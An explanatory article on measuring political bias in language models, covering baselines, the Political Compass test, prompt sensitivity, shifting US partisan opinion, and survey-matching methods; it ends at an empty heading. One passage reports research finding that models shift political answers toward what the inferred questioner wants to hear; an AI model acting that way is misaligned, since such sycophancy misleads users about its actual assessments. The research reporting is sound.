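# Measuring political bias in language models when the political baseline shifts

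## What does it mean for a language model to lean left or right?

A language model leans left or right if its answers tend to be closer to one political side than to the other. Researchers began to measure this soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the results now matter outside universities. In July 2025, the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors, and AI companies have been tuning their models against neutrality tests (Stray, Yang et al., *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 2026). Every such test compares the model with a reference, such as voters, parties, legislators or the model's own treatment of the other side. These references change over time and differ between countries.

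A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. After this training alone, it is a "base model", which continues text and often fails to answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, then usually rewarding the kinds of answers that human or automated raters prefer. Political leanings can enter through the text, the examples or the raters, and it is hard to say how much comes from each. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 post-trained models and five base models. On most of the questionnaires, the post-trained models scored left of centre and the base models did not. But the base models gave no usable answer 42% of the time on average, so Rozado called that part of the comparison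 inconclusive. Rozado also moved a model to a chosen region of the political spectrum by training it further on a modest amount of political text.

The terms left and right come from the seating of the French parliament after the Revolution of 1789, where radicals sat on the left and aristocrats on the right. Today the left usually favours more redistribution and the right freer markets. On social questions, the left tends to favour change and the right tradition. Many people are left-wing on economic questions but conservative on social ones, which is why many tests use separate scales for the two.

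### A pattern of expressed positions

Researchers can describe where a language model's answers fall politically without settling whether the model believes anything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compares 43 models with American voters, legislators and judges, defines a model's ideology by its behaviour. When repeatedly asked political questions, a model expresses fairly stable positions, which researchers can place in the same space as those of human politicians. Political scientists similarly infer a senator's position from recorded votes, without access to what the senator thinks in private.

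The analogy is limited because concern for reputation and party loyalty discourage a senator from voting one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, but nothing similar keeps a model's answers consistent. Its answers depend heavily on the wording of the question and the role that the prompt assigns, so Aldahoul and colleagues prefer to describe a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions. "This model is left of centre" is therefore shorthand for a longer statement that specifies the conditions.

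Most of this literature uses the word bias, which in statistics means the gap between an estimate and the true value. Political bias would then be the gap between a model's position and neutrality, but there is no agreed definition of neutrality. Political scientists therefore tend to speak of ideology, which they can describe as a pattern without naming a correct value. Some definitions of ideology also require the ideas to be consistent with one another. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) adopts this requirement from the political scientist Philip Converse, though it keeps the word bias. On this account, a model that agrees with both a statement and its political opposite has neither an ideology nor a bias. The term lean assumes less than bias or ideology. It describes where a model's expressed positions fall relative to a stated point, without implying that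 the point is correct.

A model's average position may be centrist because its answers are all mild or because its strong answers cancel out. For a related reason, *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) objects to placing a model at a single point and instead maps the range of views that each of 28 models will espouse, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse.

### Four choices and a subtraction

Anyone who measures a lean makes four choices. The items are the questions, statements, bills or prompts that the model has to answer. The scoring key says which answer to each item counts as left and which as right. Elicitation is the manner of asking: the wording, the language, the role, and whether the model must pick from a menu or may write freely. The anchor is the set of people or sources whose known positions fix the scale, such as voters, legislators or parties as experts rate them. On that scale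 the researcher treats one point as politically neutral, and this point is the baseline. Then

lean = the model's position − the baseline's position

and if higher numbers are further right, a negative lean is a lean to the left.

Suppose a model's answers score 4.5 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). All the numbers in this example are invented. In the model's home country, the median voter, who has as many voters to the left as to the right, is at 5.3. The two main parties are at 2.5 and 6.5, so their midpoint is 4.5. In a neighboring country, the median voter is at 3.7.

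| Baseline (invented numbers) | Baseline's position | Model's position | Lean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter at home | 5.3 | 4.5 | −0.8 | Left |
| Midpoint between the two home parties | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | Centre |
| Median voter across the border | 3.7 | 4.5 | +0.8 | Right |

All three verdicts are arithmetically correct. If the median voter in the home country moved to 4.5 over the next decade, the leftward lean in the top row would disappear even if the model's answers stayed the same.

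Sometimes a baseline is present although nobody has named one. Faulborn and colleagues collected 89 political statements, and two of the authors decided for each whether agreement counts as left or right. (They agreed well but not perfectly: Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, came to 0.77.) For each side they take the share of the model's answers that agree with that side's statements, minus the share that disagree. The score is half the difference:

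score = (net agreement with right statements − net agreement with left statements) / 2

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means equal net agreement with the left-wing and right-wing lists of statements. Whether zero is the political centre depends on the statements chosen. If the left-wing statements called for slightly higher pensions and the right-wing ones for abolishing income tax, a respondent with ordinary views would score as left-wing.

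### What "neutral" could mean

The choice of a baseline has to be justified, and the candidates rest on different ideas of what neutrality is for. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that any of them can be fully right. They argue that moderate views are also a political position, and that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They propose approximations instead, ranging from refusing to answer to presenting every reasonable view, each of which sacrifices some usefulness, clarity or fairness.

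Taking the median voter as neutral is democratic in the sense that everyone's opinion counts equally. But it makes a population's current opinions the standard for judging bias. If most voters favoured jailing journalists, a model that defended the press would count as biased. Stray and colleagues note that the many studies comparing models with public opinion do not argue that the distribution of opinion is neutral.

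Defining neutral as the midpoint between two parties gives each party equal weight, regardless of its support or how extreme its positions are. This may suit an institution that must keep both parties' trust. It also means that one party can shift the neutral point by changing its positions, even if voters' views stay the same.

Agreement with evidence is a different sort of standard, because it doesn't depend on where anyone stands politically. It suits factual questions best. In *NewsBench*, a test of how models answer questions about the news, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) score factual accuracy separately from neutrality of framing, and take both standards from experienced journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. They argue that opinion polls are not a validated standard for the quality of news answers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) also bases neutrality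 on editorial rules, under which a model fails if it presents a weak claim as equal to a well-supported one. Judging models by evidence can conflict with judging them by the median voter. If a false belief is common on one side, an accurate model will sit closer to the other side. Evidence can help establish whether the climate is changing, but it cannot by itself settle whether to favour a carbon tax, because that also depends on values.

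Equal treatment means that a model handles matching requests from opposing sides equally well. Paired-prompt tests check this without using voters or parties as reference points. They test neutrality of procedure, which the philosopher John Rawls distinguished from neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recalls Rawls's argument that the three cannot hold jointly and that neutrality of effect is impossible in any case. For example, a model could give two campaigners equally good help and still benefit one more, because that campaigner's cause had more to gain from a well-written leaflet.

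The last candidate definition leaves the judgement to users. One version asks people whether an answer favours Democrats or Republicans. Stray and colleagues think this is too weak, since a refusal can be free of slant and satisfy nobody. Their own definition considers only answers that cannot gain approval on one side without losing it on the other. Among these, it picks the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |s₁ − s₂|. They tested it with 7,434 Americans on 20 disputed issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side had an average approval gap below 5%, and lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers that simply took the reader's side. This suggests that partisans don't only want agreement. The definition still requires somebody to decide who the sides are and which people speak for them, so it depends on a reference population.

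### The Political Compass Test and its zero

Much of the early work on political bias in language models took its baseline from the Political Compass, a website that dates from 2001. Its makers thought a single left-right axis was inadequate, so they kept left and right for economics and added a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose among strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option, and a weighted sum of their choices gives two coordinates between −10 and +10. Its makers describe the test as "applicable to all democracies" and dismiss critics who want it to "blow with prevailing political winds".

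A fixed scale is useful for comparing measurements over time, but its (0, 0) point may not be politically neutral. Rozado tested model averages against what the paper calls "politically neutral 0 values" and found the 24 post-trained models at −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social one, well into the left-libertarian quadrant. On the Nolan Test, another of the eleven questionnaires, most of the same models scored as centrist. Rozado treats that result as an outlier. The results of the other ten questionnaires are a fair reason to be suspicious of it, but they don't show that those questionnaires put zero in the right place.

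The makers of the Political Compass test do not publish its scoring weights, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and reconstructed the scoring from the results. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social one. The remaining proposition, about restraining multinationals that create monopolies, affects neither. Debevc and colleagues see no reason to treat (0, 0) as the average position of today's public in any country. The propositions have changed little since 2001, although the disputes around them have changed.

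The reconstruction also showed that random answers average out at exactly (0, 0), so a model that cannot follow the questions scores as a moderate. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, scored near the centre, and half of its individual answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as random answers would. A model that answered "strongly disagree" to every question would score about +4.36 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian, even if it understood none of the questions.

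Faulborn and colleagues add survey methodologists' criticisms of the test. Its makers have published little about how they developed or piloted the propositions, some of which are loaded and some irrelevant (one is about astrology). Compared with questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, the test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices lose much of what a model might say, but defends the test as a consistent basis for large-scale comparison. That seems right for comparing models with each other, at least as far as the zero point is concerned, because the baseline cancels when one model's lean is subtracted from another's. But this does not support the claim that either model is left of centre.

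### The spinning arrow

The best-known criticism of the Political Compass Test concerns how researchers get language models to answer it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which had instructed the model to pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues dropped that instruction and put the propositions to ten models. Four of them, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT models, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant, a small model from the French company Mistral, gave one 75.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. The researchers reasoned that if a model takes a side only when instructed to, the side it takes is weak evidence about the model.

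The four orders ranged from a plain "only answer with the label" to one that added "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". One version of GPT-3.5 gave more valid answers as the orders became more forceful. Meta's Llama 2 models did the reverse, answering under plain instructions but not once the prompt mentioned dire consequences, while two versions of GPT-4 gave few valid answers under any of the four. Rewording the prompt also changed the results. When GPT-3.5 was told to state its opinion, instead of being asked how it perceived the propositions, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), farther than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own chart for the 2020 election. Both models in this part of the study nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings.

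Röttger and colleagues then let the same two models write freely, as a blogger or podcast guest might, while still instructing them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, which suggests that part of the multiple-choice score reflected a general tendency to agree. About two thirds of the changes on economic propositions moved the answer to the right. The researchers concluded that claims should be limited to a particular use and a particular way of asking, and they thought it plausible that later models would be more consistent.

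Later models have mostly been steadier, but Faulborn and colleagues still found unstable scores when they tested eleven models with 30 combinations of wording. Even so, post-trained models generally scored further left than base models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions and rephrased the prompt. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did, and the overall ideological pattern held under every rewording. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5's position on the political compass had varied widely. Perhaps a concrete motion is easier to answer consistently than a slogan, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

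Reversing a question is a stricter test than rephrasing it, because a consistent respondent should give the opposite answer. Bianchi (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, reversed the meaning of questionnaire items and found that most models' answers shifted in unexpected directions, possibly because the questionnaires were in their training text and the models were responding to a familiar format.

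The most thorough test of wording so far is by Debevc and colleagues, who ran eight open models of up to 32 billion parameters through 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and option order. Switching between the 14 languages typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Averaged over all the combinations, the larger models still scored in the left-libertarian quadrant. Debevc and colleagues also compared models from the Qwen family with and without a step of written reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, scores varied less between prompts but also moved left by a third of a point on average, so adding reasoning did not simply measure the same position more precisely.

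## How do issues become partisan, and how does the political centre move?

A test can keep the same wording for years while the parties' views on its questions change. In 2019, 82% of Americans, including 79% of Republicans, thought that public schools should require healthy children to have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) found that Republican support had dropped to 52% by October 2025, while Democratic support had stayed high. A language model's endorsement of the requirement would have matched the views of most people in both parties in 2019, but the same answer today matches the views of far more Democrats than Republicans.

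Political change can affect a test in four ways:

- A partisan gap opens on an issue that had none. The partisan gap is the difference between the shares of two parties' supporters who take a given position.
- The parties swap sides, so that the position typical of one party's supporters becomes typical of the other's.
- The whole public moves in one direction and the gap stays roughly the same.
- The agenda changes, and an old question no longer refers to a live dispute.

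### Politicians first, voters later

Most issues never divide the parties for long. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson tried to explain why race did. In the 1950s, the Democratic Party contained both northern liberals and southern segregationists, and Republicans in Congress were, if anything, the more liberal party on civil rights. The 1958 elections brought a group of liberal northern Democrats into the Senate. In 1964, the Republican presidential nominee was Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. Carmines and Stimson found that politicians separated first and party activists followed. Ordinary voters then noticed that the parties differed, and over many years their views on race and their party loyalties aligned. A scale anchored on senators would therefore have shown a partisan gap on race well before one anchored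 on voters.

Partisan sorting is the process by which people's opinions and party come to match. It can happen without any change in national opinion. Suppose two parties are the same size and half of each party's supporters favour a policy. Some years later, 80% of one party and 20% of the other favour it. National support is still 50%, but the partisan gap has grown from 0 to 60 points, and a person's answer to a question about the policy, once unrelated to their party, now predicts it well. In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), Matthew Levendusky argued that American voters sorted because politicians had moved apart and made it clearer what each party stood for. Voters more often changed their opinions to fit their party than the reverse.

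In 2002, Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey used decades of American survey data to show that the two parties' supporters had moved apart on welfare, race and cultural questions at the same time, mainly among people who knew where the parties stood. They called this conflict extension. It contradicted an older view that a new conflict displaces the previous one, so that parties fighting about abortion would stop fighting about welfare. If conflict extension continues, opinions with no obvious logical connection start to go together, and a person's answer to a question about vaccines can help predict their view on taxes.

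### Free trade and tariffs

Partisan views of trade agreements reversed quickly. During most of George W. Bush's presidency, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that such agreements had helped their family's finances. In December 2006, 44% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats said so. By April 2017, the figures were 35% and 54%, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for free trade agreements rebounds modestly, but wide partisan differences remain*. The parties had been about level as late as May 2015, so the Democratic lead appeared in less than two years.

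Republican approval of trade agreements rose, fell and rose again in Pew polls that asked whether the agreements were good for the country. Pew Research Center's *Free Trade Agreements Are Expensive* (2010) put approval at 28% among Republicans and 40% among Democrats in November 2010. (That question named the North American Free Trade Agreement and the World Trade Organization, which may have lowered both numbers.) By May 2015, 56% of Republicans approved, almost the same as the 58% of all adults. Donald Trump then made opposition to trade agreements a signature issue of his campaign, and by October 2016 Republican approval was 29%. By July 2019 it had recovered to 59%, according to a Pew poll reported by Agri-Pulse, a farming news outlet.

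Pew Research Center (2016) saw signs that Trump's attention to trade had moved Republican opinion. PBS's *GOP morphing into the anti-trade deal party* (2016) pointed to the party's growing reliance on older, struggling white voters, who were the most sceptical of trade deals. Both probably contributed, but a party's membership can hardly change enough in 17 months to produce a fall of 27 points, and then change back in the next three years. The theory that voters follow politicians explains this better. In Pew Research Center's *Americans are generally positive about free trade agreements, more critical of tariff increases* (2018), 58% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats thought Trump's proposed steel and aluminium tariffs would be good for the country. Among those who had heard a lot about the proposals, the figures were 67% and 8%. This wider gap also fits the theory, but people who follow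 the news are firmer partisans to begin with, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The size of the partisan gap on trade depends heavily on whether a survey asks about tariffs or trade agreements. *Americans Support Free Trade Agreements but Deeply Divided on Tariffs* (Dong and Friedhoff, 2025) analyses a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank that has surveyed Americans on foreign policy since 1974. Republicans and Democrats were 4 points apart on whether trade agreements are an effective way to achieve American foreign policy goals, but 54 points apart on whether tariffs are. The gap on trade agreements had narrowed from 21 points in 2015, while the gap on tariffs had widened sharply since a year earlier, when most Democrats had also called tariffs effective. A researcher who used only one of these questions would conclude that the partisan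 dispute over trade was either nearly over or growing fast, depending on the question.

Even a small amount of context changes the answers. In April 2024, Pew asked whether the United States had gained or lost more from increased trade, mentioning lower prices as a gain and lost manufacturing jobs and lower wages as losses. Nearly three quarters of Republicans said the country had lost more. Three months later, when a question about trade agreements included no such context, 53% of Republicans called them good for the country, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans take a dim view of increased trade with other countries* (2024).

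The widest gap is over something Trump's government had already done, which was to raise tariffs. In January 2026, 71% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats approved of the increases, according to Pew Research Center's *A Year Into Trump's Second Term, Americans' Views of the Economy Remain Negative* (2026).

| Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
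| Trade agreements are good for the US | Oct 2016 | 29% | 59% | 30 | Pew Research Center |
| Trade agreements are good for the US | 2018 | 43% | 67% | 24 | Pew Research Center |
| Trade agreements are good for the US | Jul 2024 | 53% | 79% | 26 | Pew Research Center |
| The US has lost more than it gained from trade | Apr 2024 | 73% | 47% | 26 | Pew Research Center |
| Trade agreements are effective | 2015 | 56% | 77% | 21 | Dong and Friedhoff |
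| Trade agreements are effective | 2025 | 80% | 84% | 4 | Dong and Friedhoff |
| Tariffs are effective | 2024 | 71% | 61% | 10 | Dong and Friedhoff |
| Tariffs are effective | 2025 | 78% | 24% | 54 | Dong and Friedhoff |
| Approve of the tariff increases | Jan 2026 | 71% | 7% | 64 | Pew Research Center |

People can approve of a policy without expecting it to work. In the same January survey, only 49% of Republicans expected the tariffs to have mostly positive effects on the country. TerBush (2026), in *A majority of Americans say Trump's tariff policies will have mostly negative impacts*, reports that this share had fallen to 40% by early October, compared with 5% of Democrats. In *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues (2026) report that 56% of Republicans called tariffs good for the economy, while 62% called them bad for the cost of living. An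 item that asks a model whether tariffs are "good" does not specify whether that means good for the economy, for the cost of living or for something else.

Despite these disputes, the public as a whole has become more favourable to trade. Dong and Friedhoff found that the share of Americans who think international trade benefits their country rose from 57% in 2017 to 79% in 2025. The share rose by 16 points among Democrats, to 87%, and by 22 points among Republicans, to 68%, so the gap between the parties narrowed only from 25 points to 19.

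### Vaccines and Ukraine

The vaccine series is simpler, because most of the change was in one party. Republican support for the school requirement fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and by another 5 points by 2025. Republicans' views of the vaccine itself changed much less. In 2016, 91% of them said the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, and in 2025 78% did, compared with 92% of Democrats. A test based on the medical question will therefore show a smaller partisan gap than one based on the school requirement. In the country as a whole, the share of people who told Gallup it is "extremely important" for parents to have their children vaccinated fell from 64% in 2001 to 58% in 2019 and 40% in 2024.

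Support for military aid to Ukraine at first showed no partisan gap. In March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion, 80% of Republicans supported sending arms (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Foreign Policy Matters*, 2024), as did 79% of all Americans (Chicago Council, *Americans Continue to Support Military and Economic Aid to Ukraine*). Eighteen months later, the Council found 50% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats in favour. Republican support fell further, to 45% in February 2024 and about 30% in March 2025. The Council's *Dramatic Rise in Republican Support for Ukraine* reports that it then rose 21 points within months, and suggests Trump's own growing frustration with Vladimir Putin as one reason.

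A partisan gap can also narrow again. Axios' *How Americans view Russia* (2022) reported a Pew survey in which 72% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans described Russia as an enemy of the United States. By 2025, the gap had grown to 22 points. A year later it was 10, because Republicans had become more hostile to Russia and Democrats slightly less so, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Have Become Less Confident in Trump's Decision-Making on Ukraine* (2026).

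Sanctions on Russia are the exception. In March 2022, 88% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans wanted to keep strict economic sanctions, according to Pew figures in Political Wire's *Americans Are United on Ukraine* (2022). The Chicago Council survey that recorded the Republican jump on arms found 77% and 74% in favour of increasing sanctions, which is also a 3-point gap. These results come from different pollsters and different questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Still, Smeltz (2026), in *Fewer Americans Support Providing Economic and Military Aid to Ukraine*, reports that majorities in each partisan group favoured more sanctions in November 2026, although overall support had fallen from 68% to 59% since July. It is hard to predict which part of an issue will become partisan. Arms and sanctions were both ways of opposing the same invasion, and a test designer in 2022 would have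 had no reason from the numbers to expect a split on one and not on the other.

### The damage, item by item

When the parties swap sides, the scoring key becomes obsolete. Take the statement "trade agreements help American families". A designer who built the key from party supporters' answers in 2006 would have counted agreement as right-wing, and one who did so in 2017 would have counted it as left-wing. If a test gives +1 for each right-wing answer and −1 for each left-wing one and takes the average, reversing the key for one item out of n changes a model's score by 2/n. The economic axis of the Political Compass has 18 propositions. On an equally weighted test of that length, one reversed key would move the score by 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and three would move it by a third of a point. (Whether a key should follow the parties at all is a matter of dispute, since free-market economists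 opposed tariffs long before Democrats did.)

A neutral test item becomes political when a gap opens between the parties. In 2019, a designer could reasonably have used the MMR requirement as a control, a question that any well-informed respondent would answer the same way. If the designer now classifies support for the requirement as left-wing, every model that always supported it is scored as giving one more left-wing answer. If the designer keeps the question as a control, the political score omits a question on which a model's answers now match one party better than the other.

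When public opinion as a whole shifts, the scoring key can stay valid while the baseline goes out of date. A model that always says trade benefits the United States would have agreed with 57% of the public in 2017 and 79% in 2025. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in both years, so agreement is still the more Democratic answer. But a researcher who compared today's model with the 2017 survey would underestimate how common its answer is.

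The effect is larger when the parties move in opposite directions by different amounts. Suppose a model calls tariffs effective in 60% of its answers (an invented figure) in both 2024 and 2025. The other figures below are from Dong and Friedhoff, except the midpoint, which is the average of the two parties' figures.

| Share calling tariffs effective | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 71% | 78% |
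| Democrats | 61% | 24% |
| Midpoint between the parties | 66% | 51% |
| All adults | 64% | 44% |
| Model (invented) | 60% | 60% |

In 2024, the model is 1 point from the Democrats and 11 from the Republicans. In 2025, it is 36 points from the Democrats and 18 from the Republicans. The Democrats had moved, but anyone who looked only at the distances would report that the model had moved towards the Republicans. The size of the apparent change also depends on the baseline. The model goes from 6 points below the party midpoint to 9 above it, and from 4 points below the whole public to 16 above it.

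A change in which issues are on the agenda is harder to measure. In 2015, Pew asked Americans about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Barack Obama's government was negotiating with eleven other countries. The United States withdrew in 2017. A model can still be asked whether the agreement was a good idea, but the question is now more about history than about any current choice. Gresser (2026), in *Trump administration trade policies have changed minds*, compares the 2015 poll, in which 51% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans viewed the agreement favourably, with a July 2026 poll in which 81% and 65% supported free trade agreements in general. Gresser, who works for a think tank that favours freer trade, concludes that opposition has largely disappeared, but acknowledges that the old question concerned a real agreement with many specific provisions and the new one a hypothetical.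 The difference between the polls therefore probably reflects the change in the question as well as a change in opinion.

The policy behind a survey question can change while the wording stays the same. In March 2026, 50% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans told Pew that the United States was not giving Ukraine enough support. "Enough" depends on what the government is giving, and Smeltz notes that there has been no major new authorization of aid since Trump returned to office. Giving that answer in 2024 meant wanting more support than Joe Biden's policy provided, but in 2026 it meant wanting more than Trump's did. Smeltz also found that 61% of Americans wanted to maintain or increase military assistance, perhaps because many of them wrongly believed that their government was still supplying equipment directly. A model whose training text ends before such a policy change could make the same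 mistake, and a test would record the mistake as an opinion.

### How long a test stays current

The parties took decades to finish swapping positions on race, but other shifts were faster. The partisan gap on the MMR vaccine requirement opened in about six years, Republican approval of trade agreements halved in 17 months, and the share of Democrats who called tariffs effective fell by 37 points in a single year. Tests of language models can stay in use for longer than these faster shifts took. Röttger and colleagues examined the Political Compass in 2024, and Debevc and colleagues were still using it in 2026, a quarter of a century after its makers wrote most of the propositions. Democratic support for tariffs fell between the two studies.

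Frequent updating also has a drawback, because some of these changes reverse. A designer who rewrote the key for trade agreements after the 2016 election would have been responding to a low point in Republican opinion that had passed by 2019. Broad questions seem to stay useful longer than specific ones. Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues reviewed fifty years of Chicago Council surveys in *The Growing Partisan Divide on US Foreign Policy*. They found steady support in both parties for general principles such as alliances and international trade, but a widening divide, especially since 2015, over how to apply them. A test made of general principles would need less updating, but it would distinguish poorly between Republicans and Democrats, as the 4-point gap on trade agreements shows.

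## Can public opinion surveys supply the baseline?

A survey can supply a baseline that moves with public opinion if it is repeated. Researchers can compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of the population's on each question, or they can find the main line of disagreement among respondents and place the model along it. Some studies use only a survey's questions and ignore how people answered them, so their results don't compare the model with the public. Asking people how slanted a model's answers seem is a separate method.

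### Matching the spread of answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of nearly 1,500 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. For each question, the researchers showed a model the options as a lettered list and recorded how likely it was to choose each letter. They left out refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. They weighted the survey respondents to resemble the population.

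They measured the gap between the two sets of answers with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1. If a question has N options in order, the distance can't exceed N − 1, which happens when one group always picks the first option and the other always picks the last. Then

representativeness = the average over all questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

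A score of 1 is a perfect match. Here is the calculation for one question with four options, using an invented public and four invented models.

| | Strongly favour | Somewhat favour | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Distance from public | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | | |
| Always somewhat in favour | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Always somewhat opposed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.70 |
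| Always strongly in favour | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Answers at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.97 |

The model that always mildly favours the policy and the one that always mildly opposes it get the same score, so a researcher can't detect a lean from representativeness alone and has to compare the model with groups on each side. Suppose the public in the table is half Democrats, who split 35, 40, 15 and 10% across the options, and half Republicans, who split 5, 20, 45 and 30%. The mildly favourable model is then 0.7 from the Democrats and 1.1 from the Republicans.

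The model that answers at random gets the best score in the table. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found this problem in practice when they put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the option marked A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to evenly spread, regardless of the model's size. Any group whose answers happen to be evenly spread will then appear well represented by the models.

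That casts some doubt on the OpinionQA results, which also cover only nine models from 2023 and earlier. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Stanford HAI's account of the study, reports that models trained only on internet text tended to resemble less educated, lower-income or conservative Americans, while newer models trained on human feedback resembled liberal, educated and higher-income ones. The newer models showed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, when polls of the public were much more mixed. The groups the models represented worst included people over 65, widows and widowers, and Mormons. Santurkar and colleagues found that, overall, the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The finding about human feedback is probably more reliable than the one about internet text, because near-random answers could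 not produce 99% approval of Biden.

Newer models mostly have the opposite problem of giving the same answer every time. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and usually got the same letter when they repeated a question. Such a model cannot match a divided public, and its best possible score against the public in the table is 0.70.

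Comparing models with each party's supporters avoids this difficulty. All six models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on most of the 1,540 Pew questions (57–63%), and on 75–82% of the 293 questions with the widest partisan gaps. Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the person identified as a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%.

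One explanation is that the models were already answering as if the questioner leaned left. When the researchers gave no identity and asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Survey researchers call a similar problem an interviewer effect. The models may also have treated the added sentence as an instruction to write like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed. But presenting the questioner as a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers only slightly to the right, so the measured lean does not depend on the models answering as if to an academic.

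### Finding the main line of disagreement

People's answers to political questions tend to be correlated. Someone who knows an American's views on guns and abortion can make a decent guess at their views on climate policy. Principal component analysis uses these correlations to compress many answers into one number. It finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most across respondents, giving large weights to questions whose answers rise and fall together.

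The researcher first turns each answer into a number, subtracts the respondents' average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Call the result z. After finding the weights from the respondents' answers, the researcher applies the same weights to the model's:

position = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Suppose questions on guns and abortion each have a weight of 0.7, a question on space exploration has a weight of 0.1, and lower numbers are further left. A model is one standard deviation to the left of the average respondent on guns and abortion, and two standard deviations above the average on space. Its position is −0.7 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −1.2, so its unusually high score on space makes little difference. The average respondent scores 0, so the procedure has a built-in baseline.

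Aldahoul and colleagues placed language models on a scale built from 60,000 people's answers to 46 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey. Every model fell on the Democratic side. The scale is the main component of those answers and accounts for 32% of their variation, so it leaves out more than two thirds of the differences between respondents.

Researchers should find the weights from people's answers before adding any models. If the calculation included dozens of similar models along with the people, the main dimension might partly reflect the difference between people and models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Swiss study of parliamentarians, fits the political space to the answers of 184 politicians and then places the models in it.

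The main dimension may not run from left to right. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the method to ten questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The first component runs from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression, and the second from traditional to secular values. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses survey weights both when standardising the answers and when averaging them by country, because an overrepresented group would otherwise shift the zero point towards its own answers.

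Projection at least accounts for how opinions go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that most distribution matching does not. In a country where half the people want both higher taxes and more immigration and the other half want neither, a model that flips a coin on each question would match the public perfectly on each question. But half of its pairs of answers would be combinations that nobody in the country holds.

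### Survey questions without the respondents

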